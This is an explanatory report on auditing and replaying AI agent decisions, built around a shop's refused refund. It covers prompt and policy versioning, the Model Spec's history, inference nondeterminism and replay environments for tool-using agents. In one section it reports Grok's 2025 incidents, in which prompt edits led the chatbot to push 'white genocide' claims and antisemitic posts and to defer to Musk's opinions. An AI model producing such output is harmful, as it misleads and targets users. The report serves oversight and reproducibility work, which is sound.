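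The engine also doesn't archive old policies. Loading a new full bundle erases the policy and data that the previous one supplied, so the shop has to store every bundle elsewhere. The revision identifier is just a string chosen by whoever publishes the bundle, and the file that contains it is optional. The identifier also doesn't cover data that the shop loads separately, such as a daily list of blocked customers.

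The logs can also have gaps. If a policy calls an outside service, Open Policy Agent can store the request and response in a field meant for replay. When an entry is too large to upload, the engine drops that field and sends the rest. It discards whole entries when decisions exceed a rate limit that the operator can set. Operators can also exclude types of decision or mask sensitive fields. Masking causes auditors the least trouble because the entry lists the fields that the engine erased or changed.

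Apart from those gaps, the method works because the engine applies fixed logic to the text of the rule. With a prompt, the shop can store the sentence "refuse refunds after 30 days" and give it to the model again, but the model may follow it on one run and make an exception on another.

### Rules in the weights

Rules that a provider trains into a model are even harder to recover. A written rule may guide the people or programs that produce training examples and grade answers, and training then adjusts the model's weights. Nobody can afterwards replace one paragraph of the rule in those weights with last year's version, so an auditor needs the old model snapshot to see the old rule in operation.

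The difference is easy to see in OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, because its text has an unusually good version history. OpenAI keeps the source and every version released since 12 February 2025 in a public GitHub repository. The release notes list updates in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026. Some of these updates changed which instruction should take priority when two conflict. Before September 2025, for instance, the "Platform" and "System" levels had equal authority. The September update renamed "Platform" to "Root" and placed it above "System".

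On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also retired most of the detailed style guidance and began calling the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and considered them similar in philosophy and practice. One change that could matter to a refund agent moved guidance on controlling side effects from root level, which users and developers cannot override, to user level, which a user can override with an explicit instruction. Mowshowitz also cites Claude Opus's assessment that this made no functional difference.

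If the shop's agent had issued questionable refunds on 28 and 30 October, an auditor could look up the rule for each day. But publishing a new document did not itself change the model, and the same snapshot might have handled both requests. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that the Spec usually aims zero to three months ahead of current behaviour, and that training may lag behind updates. Training can also teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, miss unusual cases, or produce right answers for reasons that fail in new situations. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) notes that when the October version appeared, the company again acknowledged that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the text.

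OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes its contents, apart from the overview and marked commentary, as direct instructions to the model. Five months later, however, the company wrote that the Spec's main audience was human and called it "an interface, not an implementation". An auditor can safely use a dated version as evidence of what OpenAI intended, but should not assume that the model received that text during a conversation.

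Pasting the October 2025 Spec into a current model's prompt would not restore the old rules either, because the model's later training would also affect its response. Reopening an old conversation may run it on a newer model. When OpenAI retired the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March 2026, it continued existing conversations on newer models.

OpenAI has published a set of test scenarios that measure how closely its models follow the Spec. When the company compared models over time, it applied recent policies to older models, and it acknowledges that this explains a small part of the apparent improvement. An audit should test each model snapshot against the version of the Spec that applied when the snapshot was in use.

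### The Grok incidents

Two failures of Grok in 2025 depended on which instructions the chatbot had received. On 14 May, its account on X began mentioning "white genocide" in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics. xAI, quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), said that someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. PST, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, that person had bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised stricter checks, a team to monitor Grok around the clock, and publication of its prompts on GitHub.

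Outsiders could confirm the strange replies, but they had no public prompt history to check the explanation against. The quoted statement describes the effect of the change but doesn't give its wording. The time is also uncertain by an hour, because "PST" strictly means standard time and California was on daylight time in May.

By July, the prompt's history was public. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI added an instruction to the published prompt to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", and that Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. Fortune (2025) reported another new instruction, to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. Anyone reading the repository could reasonably have blamed these edits for the posts.

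xAI gave a different account. In the statement quoted by Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company traced the problem to a change in "an upstream code path" at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The change had added a set of deprecated instructions, which affected how Grok interpreted users' posts, and it was live for 16 hours. xAI removed the old code and published a new system prompt.

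Willison compared xAI's account with the repository and found that one of the lines xAI blamed appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts, so people had been reading an incomplete record. The missing line described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison pointed out that xAI was copying prompts to GitHub by hand and recommended that the repository update automatically with each deployment. This would help, but copying only the template files could still miss text that other code adds during assembly.

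The New York Times tested Grok from outside by asking it questions as the prompts changed, and The Decoder, a technology news site, summarised the results. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions, though Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion. The tests are good evidence that Grok's answers changed during those days, and the published edits are a plausible reason. They can't establish whether the published lines, the deprecated ones or both led to the posts about Hitler.

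xAI and Musk also gave different accounts of the model's part in the failure. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that xAI blamed a faulty system prompt and not the underlying model. But in a 12 July post reproduced by Maginative, Musk said he had spent several hours on the system prompt without success because there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Both could be true if the instructions brought out a tendency that training had left in the weights. A statistical re-run of the July model, with and without the deprecated lines, could test this. It would require the model and the complete prompt from that night, and the replacement prompt on GitHub supplied neither.

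Later that month, users noticed that the newly released Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. The Decoder observed that Grok's published prompt contained no instruction to do this. xAI, quoted by Willison, explained that when someone asked the model what it thought, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then looked for what xAI or Musk had said. The company added a line to the prompt requiring answers to come from "independent analysis". Willison could link to the exact edit on GitHub, but the repository had no earlier line that explained the behavior. If xAI's explanation is right, even a complete copy of the old prompt would not have contained the rule that Grok appeared to be following.

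## Experiments on repeating a model's output exactly

An auditor with the old model snapshot and every token of the old instructions may still get a different answer, even at temperature zero, because the numerical configuration may differ. Since 2025, researchers have measured how often these differences change a model's text and how much preventing those changes slows a server.

### How rounding changes a sentence

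Computers store most quantities that are not whole numbers as floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of significant digits. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, gives an extreme example of what this does to addition:

(0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20) = 0.1

Here 1e20 means a 1 followed by twenty zeros. Near that size, neighbouring numbers in double-precision format are more than 16,000 apart, so adding 0.1 has no effect and the subtraction gives zero. In the second line the large numbers cancel first, so the result is 0.1. The numbers inside a language model differ much less in size, but a large model performs billions of additions for each token and rounds nearly all of the results.

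The order of these additions can depend on how busy the server is. Servers group requests into batches because a GPU (graphics processor) can handle many requests in little more time than one. The arithmetic is done by small programs called *kernels*, which divide up the work differently for different batch sizes. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel that adds four numbers, a, b, c and d, for each request. With only one request in the batch, the kernel splits the sum between two processing units so that neither is idle, and calculates (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, it can keep both units busy by giving each one whole sums, so it calculates ((a + b) + c) + d. If the four numbers are 0.1, 1e20, -1e20 and 0.1, the first order gives 0 and the second gives 0.1, while the exact answer is 0.2.

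Such differences rarely affect the text unless two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. On another configuration, the same model gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the software chose "have".

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined what happens after such a flip. They ran 350 requests one at a time and then again under normal load, generating 512 tokens per request each time. The two outputs for each request typically matched for hundreds of tokens. After the first mismatch, most pairs matched for few or no tokens before the next one.

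Researchers disagreed about why the order of addition varies. A common explanation, a version of which Yuan and colleagues gave, was that thousands of GPU threads finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time. It argues that generating text rarely involves operations in which the finishing order matters. A server would therefore produce the same output if it received exactly the same set of requests, but each customer controls only their own requests, and the batch size also depends on everyone else's. Engineers can remove the dependence on batch size, whereas recording the finishing order of every thread for replay would be impractical.

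### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open-weight model. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long. The model produced 80 distinct answers, and the most common appeared 78 times.

All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, through the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City", both of which are correct. Since only 8 answers diverged from the rest there, most of the 80 versions must have separated later.

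The researchers then replaced the kernels with *batch-invariant* ones, which give a request the same numerical result regardless of which other requests the server processes with it. All 1,000 answers were identical.

This test used one prompt and one model, so the figure of 80 is weak evidence about other cases. LMSYS used its serving software, SGLang, to run several tests on the smaller Qwen3-8B. Over 50 trials per test, the ordinary mode produced between 1 and 18 distinct outputs, depending on the prompt and the attention software. A deterministic mode built on Thinking Machines Lab's kernels produced exactly one distinct output in every test.

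### The odds for a long answer

Suppose that each new token has a probability p of differing from the original, given that everything before it matched. The probability that an answer of L tokens repeats exactly is then

(1 - p)^L

If each token has a 0.05% chance of differing (p = 0.05%), a 2,000-token answer repeats exactly with probability 0.9995^2000, or about 37%. A 200-token refusal letter repeats about 90% of the time. If the model first wrote 20,000 tokens of reasoning, the chance of reproducing all of it would be about 1 in 22,000. For a 2,000-token answer to repeat 99% of the time, p would have to be no higher than about 1 in 200,000.

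In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used this formula to predict how often different GPUs would produce different text. The median ratio of predicted to measured divergence rates was 1.5, fairly close given that the measured rates ranged from 0.08% to 100%.

The formula treats p as constant, but p varies within an answer. At a steady 0.05% per token, about 50 of the Feynman answers should have diverged within the first 102 tokens, but none did. No version of the full answer appeared more than 78 times, so two answers picked at random had at most an 8% chance of matching. This means p averaged at least 0.25% over the whole answer.

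The risk of a different output is concentrated at near ties, where the two highest-scoring candidates for the next token have almost equal scores. Cooper and colleagues examined 2.6 million positions in the output of three models and found that the top two scores were within 0.1 of each other at about 1% of positions, and within 0.001 at roughly one in 10,000. If there were only two candidates, a gap of 0.1 would mean probabilities of about 52.5% and 47.5% at a temperature of 1. A server may reliably repeat an answer with few near ties, yet almost never repeat another answer of the same length that has many.

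### What batch-invariant kernels do differently

Thinking Machines Lab had to change three operations, all of which add up long lists of numbers.

*Normalisation* rescales the numbers that represent each token, using the average of their squares. An ordinary kernel computes each token's sum of squares on one processor core, but may split each sum across several cores when the batch is too small to occupy them all. The simplest batch-invariant version never splits a sum, so some cores are idle when there are few requests.

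*Matrix multiplication* accounts for most of the model's arithmetic, and each number in its result is a long sum of products. Ordinary kernels divide these sums differently, and use different chip instructions, depending on the batch size. Batch-invariant kernels use one fixed configuration for every size. Thinking Machines Lab found that they were about 20% slower than NVIDIA's own library. Gond and colleagues tested the same kernels on matrices from Llama-3.1-8B and measured a peak speed 63% below the library's. They attribute the gap partly to the kernels not using newer hardware features.

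*Attention* lets each token draw on earlier tokens through a weighted sum. The server keeps earlier results in a cache, and it may read a long prompt all at once or in parts. If the kernel handles cached and new tokens separately, the grouping of the sum depends on how many tokens were already in the cache. Thinking Machines Lab therefore writes the new tokens into the cache first, so the layout is always the same. When the model generates one token at a time, the kernel also has to split the sum for speed. Ordinary kernels choose the number of pieces and divide the sum evenly, so 1,000 earlier tokens might become four pieces of 250. The new version fixes the size of a piece instead, so the boundaries stay in the same place however busy the server is. With a size of 256, for example, the same 1,000 tokens become three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

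SGLang makes random sampling repeatable at temperatures above zero. It uses a hash function to compute noise from the request's seed, then adds that noise to the scores before choosing a token.

A later optimisation can easily break batch invariance. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), a paper on language models that write and speed up GPU kernels, includes an example of attention code in which the batch size determines how many pieces the work is split into. In the paper, each new kernel must pass a test for batch invariance.

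### The cost in speed

Thinking Machines Lab measured speed on Qwen3-8B, not on the much larger model from the Feynman experiment. Generating 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with ordinary software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. An improved attention kernel reduced this to 42 seconds. Other groups have since measured the cost on newer software and larger models. Some reported running times and others throughput (tokens per second), so the first two rows below are conversions:

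| Experiment | Model | Throughput lost in batch-invariant mode |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Qwen3-8B | 38% |
| LMSYS | Qwen3-8B | About 26% on average |
| Gond and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 24% to 36% when every request uses the mode |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hy3 | Up to 74% |

Gond and colleagues object that the mode slows down customers who don't need it. In their test, SGLang generated 931 tokens per second for 11 simultaneous requests. When one of the 11 needed repeatable output, all of them had to use the slower kernels, and total throughput fell to 415 tokens per second.

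LLM-42 generates text with the ordinary fast kernels and then checks it. The checker runs the same model over a fixed number of recent tokens at a time, which keeps the order of addition the same. If the checker produces the same tokens, the server releases them. Otherwise, the server goes back to the last match, takes the checker's next token and continues from there. It also replaces the cached numbers with the checker's, because two runs can produce the same token but still have small numerical differences that affect a later one. With one request in 11 marked as deterministic, LLM-42 generated 911 tokens per second. When all requests needed repeatable output, it recomputed at most 11% of tokens.

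Zhao and colleagues keep the fast kernels and hold the batch size constant. Their system processes each new prompt alone, then generates text in batches of exactly 256, filling any empty places with dummy tokens. It was 15% to 324% faster than the batch-invariant mode of vLLM, another widely used open-source serving program. The method suits busy servers, because with only one active request it was slower than the batch-invariant mode when the batch had more than 64 places.

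To check whether output repeated exactly, Zhao and colleagues ran 32 prompts on each of three models, first one at a time and then together. For every prompt, the two answers matched. The answers were at most eight tokens long, which is far too short to catch a rare change in a token. However, the probabilities of the chosen tokens also matched exactly, and small numerical differences would appear there long before they changed the text.

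For now, repeatable output is mainly a tool for developers. LMSYS recommended its deterministic mode for debugging and reproducibility because it runs more slowly. In reinforcement learning, where a model generates answers and learns from their scores, developers want the software that generates the answers and the software that trains the model to agree exactly. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* achieved this, but its training run took 2.4 times as long.

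### Gaps in the deterministic modes

vLLM's mode is off by default. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, an operator turns it on with a single setting, and output should then be the same regardless of batch size or order. It requires a reasonably recent NVIDIA GPU or, on some other hardware, a particular attention kernel.

Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested whether that is enough. They define a system as deterministic if, for a fixed model and deployment configuration, requests with the same prompt and the same sampling state always get identical scores, down to the last bit, at each output position. They varied four things that a server may change without telling the customer. On Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode matched in all 784 comparisons, and so did SGLang's deterministic mode with its FlashAttention 3 kernel. With a different attention kernel, SGLang matched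 in only 3 of 384 comparisons of one type. On Gemma3-4B, both programs had mismatches in every category. The counts below are for FlashAttention 3:

| What changed between runs of Gemma3-4B | vLLM, ordinary | vLLM, batch-invariant | SGLang, ordinary | SGLang, deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Other requests in the batch** | 70 of 296 match | 193 of 296 | 81 of 296 | 206 of 296 |
| **Prompt read in one piece or several** | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 42 of 90 | 70 of 90 |
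| **Answer generated token by token or read in as input** | 5 of 384 | 5 of 384 | 5 of 384 | 5 of 384 |
| **Cached results reused or computed afresh** | 3 of 14 | 11 of 14 | 2 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

This is a stricter test than comparing text, because most differences in the scores would not change a token. Qin and colleagues also note that a mismatch is not necessarily a bug for the developers' purpose. But an operator would be wrong to assume that the setting works for every model. The token-by-token row matters to anyone who wants to check a stored answer by feeding it to the model as input, which is much faster than generating it again.

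Vosti, the researchers' own serving program, produced matching results in all 5,488 comparisons across seven Llama and Gemma models. It has machine-checked proofs that scheduling and caching cannot change the scores, assuming the compiler and hardware work correctly. It generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic modes.

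*Speculative decoding* is another source of variation. To save time, the server drafts several tokens with little computation and has the main model check them all in one pass. In exact arithmetic, the output at temperature zero would be the same as without drafting. *Evaluating Losslessness in Speculative Decoding Under Finite-Precision Inference* (Koziev, Sinev and Oseledets, 2026) compared outputs with and without drafting on 1,190 prompts, using Orthrus, a system that drafts and checks its own text. Only 45% of the outputs matched exactly.

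The differences come from the number of tokens processed in each pass, not from the drafts themselves. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) tested a small Qwen model with outputs of 128 tokens. Checking four tokens at a time changed 90 of 150 outputs, and merely padding each pass with dummy tokens changed 102 of 150. In every case the first difference came at a near tie between candidate tokens. Going back to one-token passes at the near ties did not prevent the differences, because the cache already held slightly different numbers. When passes were the same size with and without drafting, all 100 outputs matched, and drafting still reduced the number of passes by a quarter. *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) reports identical text with and without drafting on all five prompts tested on an ordinary processor with 32-bit arithmetic. On an Apple graphics backend with compressed weights, the scores depended on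 batch size.

*Vega-Fafnir* also found that one-token passes were no closer than the others to a higher-precision calculation. An auditor whose run differs from the original at a near tie therefore has no reason to regard either output as the model's true answer.

*Mixture-of-experts* models contain many small networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few. When two experts are nearly tied, rounding can send the token to a different one, as *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) explains. The paper's system avoids the problem by calculating with whole numbers, whose sums do not depend on order, but that helps an auditor only if the original episode ran the same way. *DiFR* (2025) notes that if each expert accepts a limited number of tokens, other customers' text can affect which expert a token reaches. Batch-invariant addition would not prevent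 this, because the other requests change which calculation runs, not just its order. Some mixture-of-experts models still repeat their output exactly, including the one in the Feynman experiment.

### Changing the hardware

All the fixes described so far assume that the replay runs on the same type of machine as the original. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a calculation that always gives the same result on one machine may give a different result on a different GPU or software version. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee does not cover changes in hardware, kernel version, number format or parallel layout.

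The effect of changing machines on a model's output depends heavily on numerical precision. Most models run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps two or three significant decimal digits and stores 1.00012 as 1. The 32-bit format FP32 keeps about seven. Yuan and colleagues ran several models at temperature zero on 12 configurations, covering every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts (two or four) and three batch sizes. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a set of maths problems, more than 90% of the outputs diverged in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

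The differences affected accuracy as well as wording. On a 30-question contest, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, or nearly three questions, across the configurations. Running entirely in FP32 almost eliminated this variation but doubled memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues also built LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32 bits. It used 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept divergence below 3.4%.

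Higher precision makes flips rarer but cannot eliminate them. Cooper and colleagues found that the share of positions at risk is roughly proportional to the size of the rounding error, so ten times the precision means about a tenth as many flips. They ran three models on four benchmarks using three generations of NVIDIA chips (the A100, L40S and H100). In BF16, between 31% and 100% of problems produced different text on at least one pair of chips. Repeated runs on a single chip differed in at most about 25% of comparisons. With LayerCast, the differences between chips fell to 0.51% or less but did not disappear.

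The researchers then used the same order of addition in matrix multiplication on all three chips. They also avoided the chips' fast matrix units, which round in undocumented ways that vary between generations, and used only instructions that follow a common standard. The text then matched on all three chips in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In the remaining combination, the output for one problem differed because of one tied token. The researchers traced this to an attention kernel they had not replaced. Their method was 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. They tested only NVIDIA chips and describe exact agreement between different manufacturers' chips as an open problem.

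The number of GPUs can also affect the output. A large model is often split across several GPUs, each of which adds up its share before the server combines the results. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) introduces *tree-based invariant kernels*, which arrange all the additions in the same tree however many GPUs share the work. SGLang's deterministic mode originally supported only one or two GPUs, because larger groups would have needed similar changes.

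Cooper and colleagues also found apparent differences between GPUs that came from a change of date. The chat template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the system prompt, so tests that ran past midnight gave the model different tokens. This alone produced apparent differences on up to 37.6% of problems that would otherwise have had none. An auditor should therefore compare the compiled instruction sets before attributing a difference to the hardware.

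### What this means for the kettle shop

If the shop runs an open-weight model on its own server, it can make the model repeat its output exactly, but the model will run more slowly. The shop would need to turn on a deterministic mode before the refusal, test that mode with its own model, and keep the same software and type of GPU available for the audit. If it replaced its A100s with H100s before the audit, the replay could produce a letter with different wording even though every record was genuine.

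A customer who rents a hosted model usually can't choose the kernels or the chips. The experiments with deterministic kernels all used models that the researchers ran themselves, so they provide no evidence that commercial services offer exact repetition. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier research in which every hosted model tested gave varying output, even with settings that should have made it repeatable. A provider could adopt a system like LLM-42, which lets a customer request deterministic output for a single call, and charge extra for those calls. The provider would still have to keep the old snapshot and a compatible machine running until the audit.

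## Experiments on replaying agents that use tools

Even if the kettle shop's model always produced the same output from the same input, a replay of the whole episode could end differently. The model would make the same order lookup, but the live database now lists the purchase as closed. That result would change the model's input, so its answer could change even without any rounding error.

### What can change outside the model

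Databases and web pages are the obvious sources of change. One agent in *Repair or Resample?* received a normal response from Wikipedia's API in the original run and a "too many requests" error in the replay. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, lists other problems with live websites, including new page layouts, leftover account history and bot defences.

Hidden randomness is harder to spot. Of the 29 runs that Liu and Lu could not replay under the declared settings, 25 stopped matching because the simulated apps printed different login credentials. The apps choose each credential's expiry time at random, so resetting the random-number generator helped. When agents work in parallel, the order in which their messages arrive can also vary. *Repair or Resample?* therefore stores the actual order and which steps depended on which.

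Retries and side effects need the most care. Suppose the refund tool pays a customer $40, the connection fails before the tool confirms the payment, and the agent tries again. If the log keeps only the second attempt, the auditor can't see why the customer received $80. A replay that calls the real tool would pay the customer a third time. In *Pollard*, Syed and Silaghi (2026) describe software for controlling and replaying agents and acknowledge that it cannot guarantee an outside action happens exactly once. If a tool finishes but the database fails before saving the result, the software cannot determine whether repeating the action is safe.

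### Building a replay environment

To run the September refusal again in December, the auditor could build an environment in these steps:

1. Start from a container image. A container is an isolated package of software and files, and the image is the stored copy from which each fresh container starts. This one needs the old harness, the old tools and their libraries. *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) ties every reported run to a record of the image's hash, the version of the parser that reads tool calls, the policy for seeds and several other versions.
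2. Load frozen data. The container needs the order database as it stood at 14:06 on 2 September, along with the old help pages and search index. For agents that browse, *WebHarbor* (2026) replaces live websites with local copies that have fixed starting data, and it covers 153 sites. *OSWorld 2.0* also hosts its own websites but leaves the open web available for searches, so some of what its agents read can still change.
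3. Connect the recorded tool responses, and decide what happens when the agent makes a call that has no recording. The environment could query the frozen database, or it could stop the run and mark the result as unknown.
4. Set the clock to the original time and restore each random-number generator to its original position. Otherwise the kettle order will look more than four months old.
5. Block external actions. Liu and Lu disabled the network in their containers. The shop's refund tool should write to the copied database, and its emails should go to a mock server that stores messages without delivering them. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends checking that server's log instead of asking the agent whether it sent the email. If the model is hosted, the auditor has to leave one connection open to the provider.
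6. Reset everything before the next run, including programs still in memory. *DeltaBox* (2026) notes that some coding agents undo changes to files but leave running programs as they were, so the two no longer agree.

A store that finds recorded responses by tool and arguments alone could return the wrong one. Suppose an agent looks up an order, refunds it and looks it up again. Both lookups have the same arguments, but the first response is "paid" and the second is "refunded". *AgentCheck* (2026), a workbench for testing agents, adds an index number to each stored call. *Chronicle* returns the third recording for the third call to a tool and raises an error if the number of calls changes, but it can miss a change in the order of calls to different tools. Syed and Silaghi identify each step partly by the step before it. In their tests, a store that did not use this history made 930 unsafe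 matches.

### Checking the environment

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) found that a restored environment can have the right hash and still behave differently from the original. They used a simulated benchmark whose tools fail at random, saved 24 states, and continued each one with a fixed script instead of a model. The five restored copies of each state behaved identically to one another, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

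The saved states did not include how far the random-number generator had advanced, so every copy resumed from the same wrong position. Once the researchers restored the correct position, all 24 states matched the original. An auditor who compared the replays only with one another would have missed the fault. Comparing only final results would not have revealed it either, because the script retried failed calls until they worked and the final score never changed.

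Researchers differ in how strictly they check a restored state. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) rebuilt coding environments by rerunning 11,702 recorded commands, and 99.99% gave the same return code as before. A return code shows little more than whether a command succeeded. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) required every tool response to match byte for byte.

Even a strict check covers only what happened in the original episode. Liu and Lu built two reconstructions of one run that agreed on printed output, database contents and test results. In one, 20 logins had produced 20 different credentials, while in the other they had all produced the same one. When Liu and Lu added a logout and tried the first credential again, it still worked in the first reconstruction but not in the second. If an auditor changes the episode, the altered run may likewise depend on state that the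 original never used.

### How much of a run repeats

Khatchadourian's *Replayable Financial Agents* measured repetition in two synthetic workflows with 50 cases each. In compliance triage, an agent investigates a suspicious transaction and decides whether to escalate it, dismiss it or investigate further. It can check sanctions lists, fetch a customer profile and calculate a risk score. In data operations, the agent decides whether to fix, escalate or quarantine faulty records. The study covers 2,957 runs across 12 combinations of model and workflow, with eight runs per case for local models and three for hosted ones.

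The table gives the percentage of cases in which every run agreed. "Tools" means the runs used the same set of tools, and "order" means they made the same sequence of calls, including repeats.

| Model | Compliance: decision | Tools | Order | Data: decision | Tools | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen 2.5 7B** | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| **GPT-OSS 20B** | 86 | 100 | 92 | 84 | 80 | 74 |
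| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | 68 | 88 | 66 | 94 | 76 | 70 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 68 | 59 | 41 | – | – | – |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 82 | 100 | 44 | 84 | 56 | 26 |
| **Claude Opus 4** | 72 | 98 | 44 | 64 | 36 | 20 |

In compliance triage, Sonnet always used the same tools for a given case, but often in a different order or a different number of times. That may be harmless if the lookups are independent. In data operations, the set of tools changed in 44% of cases, so some runs may have consulted different evidence or attempted different actions. In three compliance cases, GPT-OSS made the same sequence of calls every time but reached different decisions.

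These are older models, and the table is a poor guide to which of them is more reliable. The local models ran at temperature zero with a fixed seed, while the Claude models used their provider's default settings. Gemini 2.5 Pro covered only 44 compliance cases, and Opus only 25 data cases. A twelfth combination, a text-only model that never called a tool, scored 100% in every column.

Some of the agreement on decisions may also come from the parser, which filled in "investigate" or "quarantine" when it couldn't find a valid decision in the model's text. The logs don't distinguish these defaults from real choices. The agent apparently quarantined the record with a negative trade price in all three runs, but at least one of those decisions could be a default.

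A later study, *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), fixed this and recorded more. It ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 cases. Agreement here means the average share of runs that matched the most common result for their case. It was 94% to 95% for decisions and 67% to 69% for the order of tools. When the comparison also included each call's arguments and results, agreement fell to 52% for Terra and 45% for Sonnet.

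In one case, Sonnet called the same four tools in the same order and reached the same decision in all three runs, so a log of tool names would not distinguish them. But in one run it searched past fixes with a slightly different phrase and found nothing, while in the other two it found an entry describing 50 earlier cases.

Agreement also cannot show that a log is complete. Khatchadourian took records of 48 runs that agreed perfectly and deleted the first tool call from each, and the records still agreed perfectly.

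### Strict replay, permissive replay and forks

ActiveGraph, the software described in *The Log is the Agent*, has two replay modes. Strict replay stops at the first difference from the log. Permissive replay, the default, uses a stored response whenever the request matches and makes a fresh call when it doesn't. If a developer has edited a prompt, for example, permissive replay sends the new prompt to the model. A step that reads the current time can pass permissive replay and fail strict replay. An auditor who wants to verify the record should use strict mode, since a permissive replay may contain new model output.

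The software comes with an investment-research demonstration that produces 671 events, including 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. Two runs gave byte-identical logs, but both used stored responses instead of a live model.

ActiveGraph can also *fork* a run, which means copying its history up to a chosen event and continuing separately from there. If a 200-step run is forked at step 150, the earlier steps come from the log and only the later ones need new calls. The software then lists which objects and links differ between the two versions. In the kettle case, the auditor could fork the run just after the order lookup, change the order date to the delivery date and let the model answer again.

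An auditor can instead run only the tools live. *Chronicle* includes an incident in which an agent confused an order number with a refund amount. Its test gives the current refund tool the recorded model response, with the wrong amount, and checks whether a new limit blocks the payment. Across six such incidents, the tests failed the faulty tools and passed the corrected ones. A test that also replayed the old tool response failed both, because the new code never ran. All six incidents used simulated models, so they show that the method works on known faults but don't measure how often it would find unknown ones.

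Later forks preserve more of the original episode. In *Repair or Resample?*, forks that kept two or three recorded steps reproduced the original failure about 10 percentage points more often than complete re-runs. For forks that kept at least nine recorded steps, the difference was about 26 points.

After the fork, a hosted model's output is unpredictable again. Syed and Silaghi write that independent re-runs of their hosted tests would be "new stochastic experiments rather than exact replays". Pollard returns what the model produced but can't repeat the random sampling behind it or restore outside systems that have since changed. In a small test, Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a hosted model at temperature 1, and none of four comparisons matched. However, a server they controlled reproduced all 34 calls.

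### Is a recording enough?

Researchers disagree about whether an auditor needs to run the model at all. *Faramesh* (2026), a paper on software that decides whether agents may carry out their proposed actions, argues for relying on the record under the heading "Replay Is Not Re-execution". Its replay checks a stored request against a policy and leaves out the model's reasoning, which is random and may change over time.

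Accountability often concerns what someone did, whatever the reason. If the record shows that the agent refused a valid refund, the shop owes the customer money regardless of what happened inside the model. Every auditor who replays a recording gets the same result, and the recording costs almost nothing to replay and remains usable even if investigators never get access to the model. Replaying it is also safe, since Syed and Silaghi observed no outside calls in 155 tests of Pollard's strict mode.

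A fresh run, however, can mislead. *Repair or Resample?* repeated 54 successful runs three times each under the same configuration, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed. If the shop ran the kettle request again and the agent approved it, that single approval would be weak evidence about the refusal in September.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that a claim about causes needs an experiment. A transcript can show that an outdated help page came before a refusal, but not whether the agent would have refused without it. To find out, the auditor has to restore the agent's state from just before the refusal, remove the page and run the model again. Asking the model why it refused is no substitute, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes replay from asking a model to invent a rationale afterwards.

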